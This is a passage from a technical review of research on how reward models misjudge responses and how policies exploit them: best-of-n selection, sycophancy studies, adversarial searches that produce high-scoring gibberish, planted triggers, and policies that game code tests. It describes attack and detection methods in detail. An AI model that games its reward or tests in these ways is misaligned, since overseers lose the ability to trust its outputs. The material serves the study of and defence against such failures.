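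The baseline reward model also made both kinds of formatting more common. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that deleting the formatted examples had not removed the bias. That is plausible for bold text, but the baseline's win rate for lists was 51%, which is indistinguishable from chance on 200 pairs. It more likely favored something that tends to accompany lists, such as a fuller answer. The selected responses alone would therefore have suggested a bias toward lists that the paired test did not find. Better evidence for the planted bias is that, when choosing among responses from the same policy, the biased reward models typically increased formatting more than the baseline did.

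### Selection and sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to add or remove with a simple edit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by selecting responses with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" describes an experiment that sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used a reward model to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The experiment measured whether the assistant's feedback on an argument followed the user's opinion of it, whether its factual answers shifted toward a user's guess, and whether it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The comparison condition used the same reward model but placed an exchange before the conversation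 in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

Selecting with the ordinary reward model made two of the three sycophantic behaviors, shifting answers and repeating the poem mistake, less common than in the policy's usual responses. But the ordinary model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the version with the added request for truthfulness, so it still discouraged these two behaviors too little.

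Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed, even though best-of-n selection with the same reward model had made this rarer. The two experiments used different starting policies and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the optimization method. An average over prompts can also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as Shapira and colleagues later found when they separated prompts by whether agreeing responses scored higher.

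In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and this time instructed the helpful-only model to agree with them convincingly. They sampled many more responses, 4,096 for each misconception, and used different reward models to select one. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An idealized reward model that always preferred a truthful response still ended up with a sycophantic one about 25% of the time.

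The idealized model could fail only when none of the 4,096 responses was truthful, so its 25% failure rate is due to the policy. Of the reward model's 75% failure rate, only the remaining 50 percentage points are due to its own mistakes.

The researchers also used selection to produce strong test cases, taking the sycophantic response that an earlier reward model scored highest out of 4,096. The Claude 2 reward model scored this response above a truthful correction 95% of the time, partly because the correction gave no explanation and so had less detail. When the truthful answer explained the error, the sycophantic response usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

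Later work on the origins of sycophancy gives another reason to measure the policy first. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open model families at successive stages of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the results don't show that any particular reward model is unbiased.

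### When a feature comes with better answers

In the previous section's example, lists became more common because they tended to appear in long answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers similarly tended to contain an irrelevant feature, and tested how reward models responded.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, was trained to write two kinds of response to prompts containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and repeatedly mentioned "AI" regardless of topic. The other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Crowdworkers who judged responses to 1,000 prompts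 produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings, however, scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. When this reward model selected among responses from the policy, the share mentioning "AI" rose from 20% at $n = 1$ to 60% at $n = 16$. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other features, including promotion of Tesla and statements about the model's wish to keep running, and selection made all nine more common.

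The selected responses so far point to a real shortcut. But "AI" also became more common when Hahm and colleagues selected responses with four well-regarded public reward models trained without this policy's responses, even though all four usually scored "AI" lower in direct comparisons. In pairs with similar content, they scored the version with "AI" higher only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time.

The average scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show why. In the pairs with similar content, responses with "AI" averaged 3.18 and those without it averaged 7.70. Among the policy's own responses, those with "AI" averaged −6.34 and those without it averaged −37.4. The word lowered scores by a few points, while the difference in quality raised them by about thirty. A perfect reward model would also have made "AI" more common, because the policy produced few good responses without it.

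The result reversed when SARM, one of the four public reward models, selected among responses from two ordinary models in which "AI" had no such connection to quality. Between $n = 4$ and $n = 16$, the share mentioning "AI" fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.4% for one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other. Hahm and colleagues also trained new policies with a weaker link between the word and quality, and a new reward model for each. The share of responses with "AI" still rose from 11% to 33.2% when those responses were only slightly better than the rest, but it didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

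This complicates what the study found about reward models designed to resist shortcuts. Hahm and colleagues trained three kinds on the same preference data:

- InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can keep, so that it discards details unrelated to preferences.
- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- RRM adds training pairs in which the losing response answers a different prompt, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear equally often on both sides.

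As $n$ grew, the share of selected responses mentioning "AI" rose almost identically under RRM, InfoRM and WARM, even though the three reward models favored the word to very different degrees. When the researchers compared responses with similar content, the version with "AI" won 62.6% of the time under RRM, 87% under InfoRM and 96.8% under WARM. These differences barely affected which responses were selected because quality dominated the choice in every case. The selection results show that none of these methods would stop such a policy from using the word more often, but they can't show which method left the reward model least biased.

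A researcher could look for this problem before selecting any responses. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and tested whether each prompt's responses fell into two separate groups, one scoring higher than the other. The test flagged 50 prompts for their policy and only 2 for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the trigger they had planted. However, fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained it, so the test is better for raising suspicion than for confirming it.

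### Cost and reach

Selection is easy to run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that it requires no extra training and works with almost any model. The main selection experiment by Hahm and colleagues needed at most 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, or 8,000 in all. Researchers can also compare two reward models directly by scoring the same saved responses with both. MBR takes more computation because it compares candidates with one another, which requires up to 10,000 comparisons per sentence with 100 samples. Amrhein and Sennrich reduced the computation by having COMET process each sample once and reusing the result.

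The winners are also ordinary samples from the policy, so they tend to be readable. Amrhein and Sennrich could spot the wrong year because the rest of the sentence was a reasonable translation. A reader can compare a winner with the candidates it beat, which came from the same prompt and model. Reinforcement learning allows this comparison only if researchers save the rejected alternatives during training.

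Best-of-n selection can only make more common what the policy already writes. A researcher can widen the range of candidates by prompting the policy to behave badly, as Sharma and colleagues did, or by adding responses from other models. Either change also alters which features appear together, and therefore which ones selection makes more common. To find a shortcut that none of these models would write by chance, a researcher has to search for high-scoring responses directly or train a policy to produce them.

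## Evidence from adversarial search

Training a policy to score highly is an inefficient way to find a reward model's mistakes, because many high-scoring responses are good. When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, the policies often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An adversarial search looks specifically for bad responses that score highly. Since the reward model rates these responses as good, every such search needs another way to identify them as bad.

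### Rewarding disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. Write $r_1$ for the target's score and $r_2$ for the second model's, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

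The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives the reference policy's responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less reward than one that clears it. Below the threshold, the policy can increase its reward only by raising the target's score. Above it, the policy increases its reward mostly by lowering the second model's score, because the researchers set $\lambda$ to between 8 and 12. They then kept only responses for which $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy.

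Splitting each score into quality and error, as before, shows why $\lambda$ has to be large. If $r_1 = q + e_1$ and $r_2 = q + e_2$, then

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda - 1)\,q + e_1 - \lambda e_2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, quality cancels out, so a good response that the two models disagree about could score as well as a bad one. With $\lambda = 10$, every extra point of quality lowers the policy's reward by nine points. The threshold is also necessary because without it the policy could write bad responses that both models score poorly. In simulated experiments with a known true reward, the full method produced exploited outputs, under the strict definition given earlier, 93% of the time. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

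The last term in the formula is a weakness of the method because a policy can also earn a high reward by finding good responses that the second model badly underrates. A trusted judge still has to check the results. Moderate disagreement between the models is little evidence of a low true reward. Among ordinary responses, the gap between the models had almost no correlation with the true reward (−0.05), while among the responses found by the search the correlation was −0.70.

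The two reward models in the simulated experiments were trained on the same data and differed only in its random order. Even so, the search found a strictly exploited output for every held-out prompt, compared with 1.3% of prompts for ordinary over-training. Errors this large can therefore arise by chance in a single training run, and may not recur in another run on the same data.

### Three reward models with three weaknesses

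Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading public reward models. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced which response. Two large language models also judged the pairs, with the responses in both orders. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher but the judge preferred the other one.

| Target reward model | Over-training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
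|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The judges mostly agreed except on Llama-Nemotron-70B, where people accepted 83% of the attacks as successful and Llama 405B accepted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. Llama 405B and the target come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes, though the experiment didn't test this. LLM judges could also accept too many attacks. When an older method attacked Skywork-Gemma-27B by swapping words for synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the attacks as successes and people counted 20%. Part of that gap may exist because the annotators could call two responses equally good. An audit relying on a single LLM judge could have reached quite different conclusions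 about the same reward model.

Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron-70B tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B rewarded text without punctuation. None of these resembles the extra formatting that ordinary over-training produced. Responses found by attacking one model transferred poorly to the others, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. A developer therefore can't infer from one reward model whether another has the same weakness.

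An adversarial search may not find all of a reward model's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever works, and Bukharin and colleagues describe their adversarial responses as not very diverse. A search that settles on responses with missing punctuation has found one weakness of Nemotron-4-340B, and a new run with a different second model might find another.

### Retraining on the finds

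The researchers next used the adversarial responses as training data. They paired each one with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and marked the ordinary response as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against conventional ones. The best policy trained against a repaired model was only slightly better than the best trained against a conventional one, so the repair mainly delayed the decline. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Using more than about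 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, probably because the pairs were so similar.

The adversarial examples probably taught the new reward models something specific, though it is unclear what. Every rejected example was strange and every preferred one was ordinary, so the models may have learned to penalize strange text in general without unlearning any particular shortcut. However, RRM, which trains on answers borrowed from other prompts, should also teach this general penalty, and policies trained against it declined sooner than those trained against the new models.

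The search's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a stronger or different search might still succeed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how much the result depends on search effort. They took responses that people had rejected, tried 256 small edits at each step, and kept the highest-scoring versions, for up to 512 steps. They used only prompts on which the reward models had originally ranked the responses correctly. With smaller search budgets, the same reward models looked misleadingly robust.

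The kind of edit mattered as well. The table gives the share of rejected responses that ended up outscoring the preferred one.

| Kind of edit | Ordinary reward model | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained on several kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93% | 74% | 63% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% | 97% |

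The most natural-looking edits were also the hardest to defend against. With these edits, the search took about 49 steps on average to defeat the ordinary reward model and 83 to defeat the one with the broadest training, so the broader training slowed the search but rarely kept it from succeeding.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

A search doesn't need a second judge if it only considers text that anyone would recognize as bad. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and applied a fixed substitution to the tokens it wrote (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), so that the reward model saw only nonsense. The policy received only the score and learned which nonsense scored best.

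The attack's main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts received an average score of 17.5. Nonsense responses made with one substitution averaged 33.6, and 97.6% of them outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Those made with another substitution averaged 43.8, and all of them outscored GPT-5's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 26.3 points implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense. The attack also worked on a related reward model built on Qwen.

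Random token sequences averaged −3.4, and none beat GPT-5. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.2, and only about 1% beat GPT-5. These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to any text unlike its training data. It gives most nonsense low scores but scores particular patterns extremely highly, and the policy had to find those patterns.

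These results show that the reward model has an enormous error, but they don't identify anything it overvalues in the usual sense. The researchers cut one set of responses short at various lengths and scored the truncated versions. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and above 30 at the full 2,048. No short fragment explains the score, and the responses have no feature that a person could name and test for in ordinary answers.

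Readable answers can also earn undeserved rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) searched for answers that would win credit from a grader without containing the correct solution. It found three patterns: confident prose that talks around the question, false claims that two expressions are equivalent, and plausible reasoning that ends in the wrong choice. The questions had known answers, so showing that the credit was undeserved did not require a second reward model.

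### Steering a bad writer toward high scores

Most chatbot requests have no answer key to check a reward model's scores against. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) addresses this with REFORM, which generates responses using a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write what people would reject. At each step, the policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM picks one based on both the reward model's score for the text so far and how natural the token is. The resulting responses should be fluent and score highly even though they are bad.

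REFORM also steers a well-behaved policy toward low scores, which produces good responses that the reward model underrates. Ordinary optimization makes such responses rarer, and someone reading optimized outputs is unlikely to notice that they are missing. On two datasets about helpfulness and safety, REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompting an LLM to vary chosen attributes. It did about as well as those simpler methods at finding overrated bad responses. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad.

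Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, generated variants that it misjudged, and retrained on the original data plus the corrected variants. The new reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, though slightly less robust in one comparison involving capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three pairs and nine pairs.

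Like the other searches, REFORM finds examples of failures but does not explain them. Pathmanathan and Huang say an explanation would require further analysis of the features in the collected responses. Other methods search directly for biases stated in plain language.

### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, a researcher can score every possible response instead of only those a policy happens to write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

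Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs, profanity and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also ranked ordinary terms for some minority groups among the lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms appeared mainly in unsafe or rejected examples during training.

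Few people would name any group of people as the greatest thing ever, so a low rank isn't necessarily a mistake. To check, the researchers compared the models' rankings with those from a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of roughly 7,500 entries, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The site's users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 6,400 places.

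The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For a question about the greatest thing, this could be because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in two for "best". For "worst", it appeared in eight. The tendency may come from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words.

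Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which found high-scoring strings that were often ungrammatical and full of emoji. Answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. That pattern could plausibly appear in a real policy, but the ungrammatical strings probably wouldn't. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their findings carry over to training with a KL penalty.

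### Whether an ordinary policy would go there

A developer might reasonably ignore an error that no policy would ever reach, and the formula for KL-penalized training suggests that the gibberish is such an error. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, a 26-point lead multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{26/0.05} = e^{520}$. But the gibberish is 2,048 tokens long, so for one such string to become as common as all ordinary answers together, the reference policy would have to give each token a probability of about 78% on average. The probabilities of many similar strings could add up, but it is hard to see how scrambled text could come close.

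Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their policy could only produce nonsense, so it had no higher-scoring sensible answers to return to. Even without a KL penalty, an ordinary policy that starts with sensible answers would have trouble finding the rare nonsense patterns that score well, because drifting into typical nonsense would lower its reward long before it found them.

The objection is weaker against searches that stay close to normal text, and two experiments suggest that the errors these searches find matter in ordinary training. In the first, retraining with Adv-RM allowed policies to improve for longer. In the second, Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against reward models with and without adversarial training. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and an LLM judge preferred their answers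 slightly more often, by 46% to 43% with the weaker of two KL penalties and 46% to 40% with the stronger. This happened even when the adversarially trained reward model fitted held-out preference data worse than the original, so better accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Neither experiment shows that an ordinary policy would have found the same errors. Making a reward model robust against one kind of strange text may also make it more robust against others, and the over-trained policies that Bukharin and colleagues examined mostly had different faults. To find out whether an ordinary policy exploits a particular feature, a researcher would have to look for that feature in the policy's responses as training continued.

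Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried to meet the objection in advance. Their search policy, the Hacker, starts from the same model that developers will later train, and a KL penalty keeps it near that model. It earns reward for scoring highly and for evading an Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response deserves its score. The two train against each other. The Auditor then stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains on the reward

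$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine and $\gamma$ sets how harshly to punish suspicion. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative one by a small number would raise it.

The researchers tested this on sycophancy, long-windedness, and programs that game their tests instead of solving the problem, using Llama-2-7B as the policy.

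| Measure | Before training | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 36% | 72% | 58% | 38% |
| Helpfulness score | 41 | 77 | 68 | 77 |
| Average length in tokens | 148 | 347 | 268 | 162 |
| Programs that game the tests | 4% | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 29% | 34% | 32% | 36% |

The Auditor may have learned to recognize who wrote a response rather than whether it exploits the reward model, because its genuine training examples were preferred responses from a dataset and its exploited ones came from the Hacker. On a balanced test where both kinds of response had similarly high rewards, it gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.82 of being genuine and exploited ones 0.19, but that test has the same problem. The results of training the policy with the Auditor are stronger evidence that it detects exploitation.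 If it had penalized responses merely because the policy wrote them, it would have held back useful changes along with harmful ones, but helpfulness rose as much as it did under plain PPO.

Training the Hacker only on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophantic answers in conversation from 36% to 59%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that exploiting one kind of error makes a policy more likely to exploit others. Someone who saw only the sycophantic answers might therefore conclude that the reward model overvalues sycophancy, when the policy had carried the behavior over from another task.

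### Errors that both reward models share

A search based on disagreement can't find an error that both reward models make. Suppose each model's error consists of a shared part $s$ and a part of its own, $u_1$ or $u_2$. With $\lambda = 10$, the search maximizes

$$-9\,(q + s) + u_1 - 10\,u_2.$$

The shared error appears only in a sum with quality, so the search steers away from it just as it steers away from quality. If both models overrate confident answers, for example, Adv-RM will tend to produce hesitant ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly.

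Reward models often seem to share errors. On the ranking of 7,500 things and concepts, the average rank correlation was 0.55 between pairs of reward models but only 0.29 between reward models and people. Some of that gap arises because the website's users answered a different question, but a second reward model's scores are clearly not independent of the first's.

The underlying language model is one source of the overlap. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten reward models ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", and words for relationships, such as "friends". Models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models favored the relationship words. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data,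 and it was already present in the language models before any preference training. Two reward models with the same base may therefore share errors that comparing them wouldn't reveal. Choosing a second model with a different base should help, but it can't remove errors that come from the preference data or from tendencies common to all language models. Groups of reward models used together in training have the same limitation.

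A search doesn't need a second reward model when correctness can be checked. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator alters correct reasoning steps to introduce errors that the reward model won't detect. Its success depends on whether the altered step is actually wrong, so a step that every reward model wrongly accepts would still count. Tone, tact and the quality of an explanation can't be checked this way, so people still need to read what a search finds.

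## Evidence from policies trained in the laboratory

Researchers who train a policy against a reward model can measure policy drift, the change in how often a feature appears in the policy's responses as training continues. They have to think of the right feature to count, which is easiest when they planted the error in the reward model themselves.

### Sudoku grids that end in 7

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three reasons a reward model can score bad text highly: mistakes in the labels, misleading patterns in correctly labeled data, and gaps in the data. It illustrates each with Sudoku, where no number may repeat in any row, column or three-by-three box. The policy received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid, read row by row, and filled in the rest. The reward model estimated the probability that the finished grid was valid.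 A simple program can check validity exactly, so the true reward was always known.

In one experiment on simulated labeling mistakes, a reward model was trained on a million grids, half of them labeled valid. Of those labeled valid, 500 were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. Its average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. The mislabeled grids did little harm without optimization against the reward model. A policy that simply imitated the grids labeled valid, including the 500 mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

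The second experiment had no labeling mistakes. The invalid grids were random, and 99.9% of them repeated a number in the bottom row, so a reward model could classify nearly every grid correctly by checking that row alone. The reward model's accuracy was 99.9%. Early in training, 91% of the policy's grids had no repeats in the bottom row, but 93% of those grids were still invalid, and their average reward was 0.98. Drift would have been misleading here because a bottom row without repeats is a real requirement of Sudoku, and someone counting only that feature would have concluded that the policy was learning the rules.

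In the third experiment, every grid in the reward model's training data ended in 1. The reward model wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. The trained policy again earned an average reward above 0.8, even though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

Pang and colleagues also found the second and third problems in ordinary language tasks. In one task, experts had marked the errors in translations from Chinese to English, and a reward model learned to predict whether each word was free of error. The experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. The score on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 during it.

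When the researchers repeated the experiment, the policies overused different words. One overused "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", and another overused "in accordance with". Both the reward model and the policy were new in these runs, so either could explain the change. Either way, a list of overused words from one run may not apply to the next.

Gaps in a reward model's training data had equally odd effects. One reward model, which judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, had no summaries shorter than seven tokens in its training data. More than 90% of the summaries from the policy trained against it had two tokens or fewer. Another policy was trained against BLEURT, a translation metric that, like COMET, learned from human ratings. Only 58 of BLEURT's 247,157 training translations were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40%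 of their three-word sequences were repeated. For long sentences, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and less repetitive ones 42.3. The policy's translations became more repetitive as training continued. By the covariance formula, a feature that the reward model ignores should not become more common on its own, so repetition may have accompanied something else that BLEURT rewarded.

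### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

A second experiment with BLEURT had a stranger result. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained translation models in the ordinary way and then tuned them to score well on one metric at a time. They used minimum risk training, a close relative of reinforcement learning. For each source sentence $x$ with human translation $y$, the model proposes a set $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ of candidates, 12 in this case, and training lowers the expected loss

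$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Delta$ is small when the metric scores the candidate highly. Candidates with good scores therefore become more probable.

The English-to-German model trained on BLEURT translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same short German review, which praised a hotel's location and helpful staff. It translated another 386 as a copy of the review that differed only in one capital letter. The two versions made up 36% of its output. BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference, but it scored the review highly whatever the reference was, giving it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a".

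At that point BLEURT's average score had risen by 15%, while BLEU had fallen by 100% and four other metrics, including COMET, had fallen from positive to negative values. The output had also become much less varied. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which corresponds to 3,003 different sentences. The model's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 different sentences used equally often.

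BLEURT's error explains why the review scored well, but many other texts might have scored well too. To find out why the translation model produced this one, Yan and colleagues searched its original training data, a standard collection of 4.3 million sentence pairs. They found many hotel reviews, in which sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable" kept recurring. The model had been trained on so many reviews that it could easily produce another. They suggest that BLEURT may have learned not to penalize such reviews because some of its training examples came from the same kind of translation corpus.

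An exploited output reflects the policy's habits as well as the reward model's errors. Pang and colleagues found repetition but no hotel reviews when they used a smaller version of BLEURT and a German-to-English policy. Even with the same version of BLEURT, Yan and colleagues saw no such collapse in translation into English. Someone who studied only those models could have concluded that BLEURT was safe to optimize.

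A German-to-English translation model trained to maximize another metric, BARTScore, often just repeated "Mallorca!" BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and repeated words are easy to predict. The repetition therefore points to the metric's error, but the choice of word probably comes from the training data.

### How much of the reward gain was length

These failures were easy to see. Singhal and colleagues instead studied policies that appeared to be working, including a WebGPT policy that more than doubled the length of its answers.

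They used the 20-token length bands described earlier to estimate how much of the reward gain was not due to length. If $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall into band $b$ and $\bar{r}_b$ is the average reward there, this part of the gain is

$$\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\big).$$

Dividing this by the total gain gave the 2% reported earlier for WebGPT. Few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, which makes that figure less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average length at 120 tokens instead of 230. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, but the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

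They then trained policies on a reward that depended only on length,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset. Language models standing in for human annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the reference policy. As a further check, the researchers had the same annotators judge the longest of eight answers sampled from the reference policy.

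| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward worked about as well as the reward models, but not simply because the simulated annotators liked long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Something besides length must have changed, even though the reward measured nothing else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was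 53%. This is a real case of a feature rising without being rewarded, like the lists in the earlier example.

The reward models' scores were much more strongly correlated with length than the labels they learned from. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers tracked the difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair throughout training. For most pairs, it stayed near zero. Where the reward model made a confident prediction, it usually favored the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one. The model seems to have learned about length from a small number of easy pairs and learned little from the rest.

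None of the changes they made to PPO, including a length penalty, kept answers as short as the reference policy's.

### Errors that a whole group of reward models shares

Yan and colleagues got rid of the hotel reviews by averaging BLEURT with a second metric without the same flaw. Developers can similarly train several reward models and combine their scores into an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this helps.

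Researchers trained five versions of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each version saw. They then turned each version into a reward model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about optimized responses, especially when they came from different versions of the language model. For both summaries and chatbot answers, two reward models built from different versions picked different responses in best-of-16 selection more than half the time.

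Ensembles of five reward models helped, particularly when each model came from a different copy. When these ensembles chose the best of n summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from a single copy and 85.3% for individual reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies against an ensemble and against each of its members separately, and looked for features that drifted in the same direction every time. They found five:

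- Chatbot answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had chosen or rejected them. The share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble.
- Those summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post doubled.
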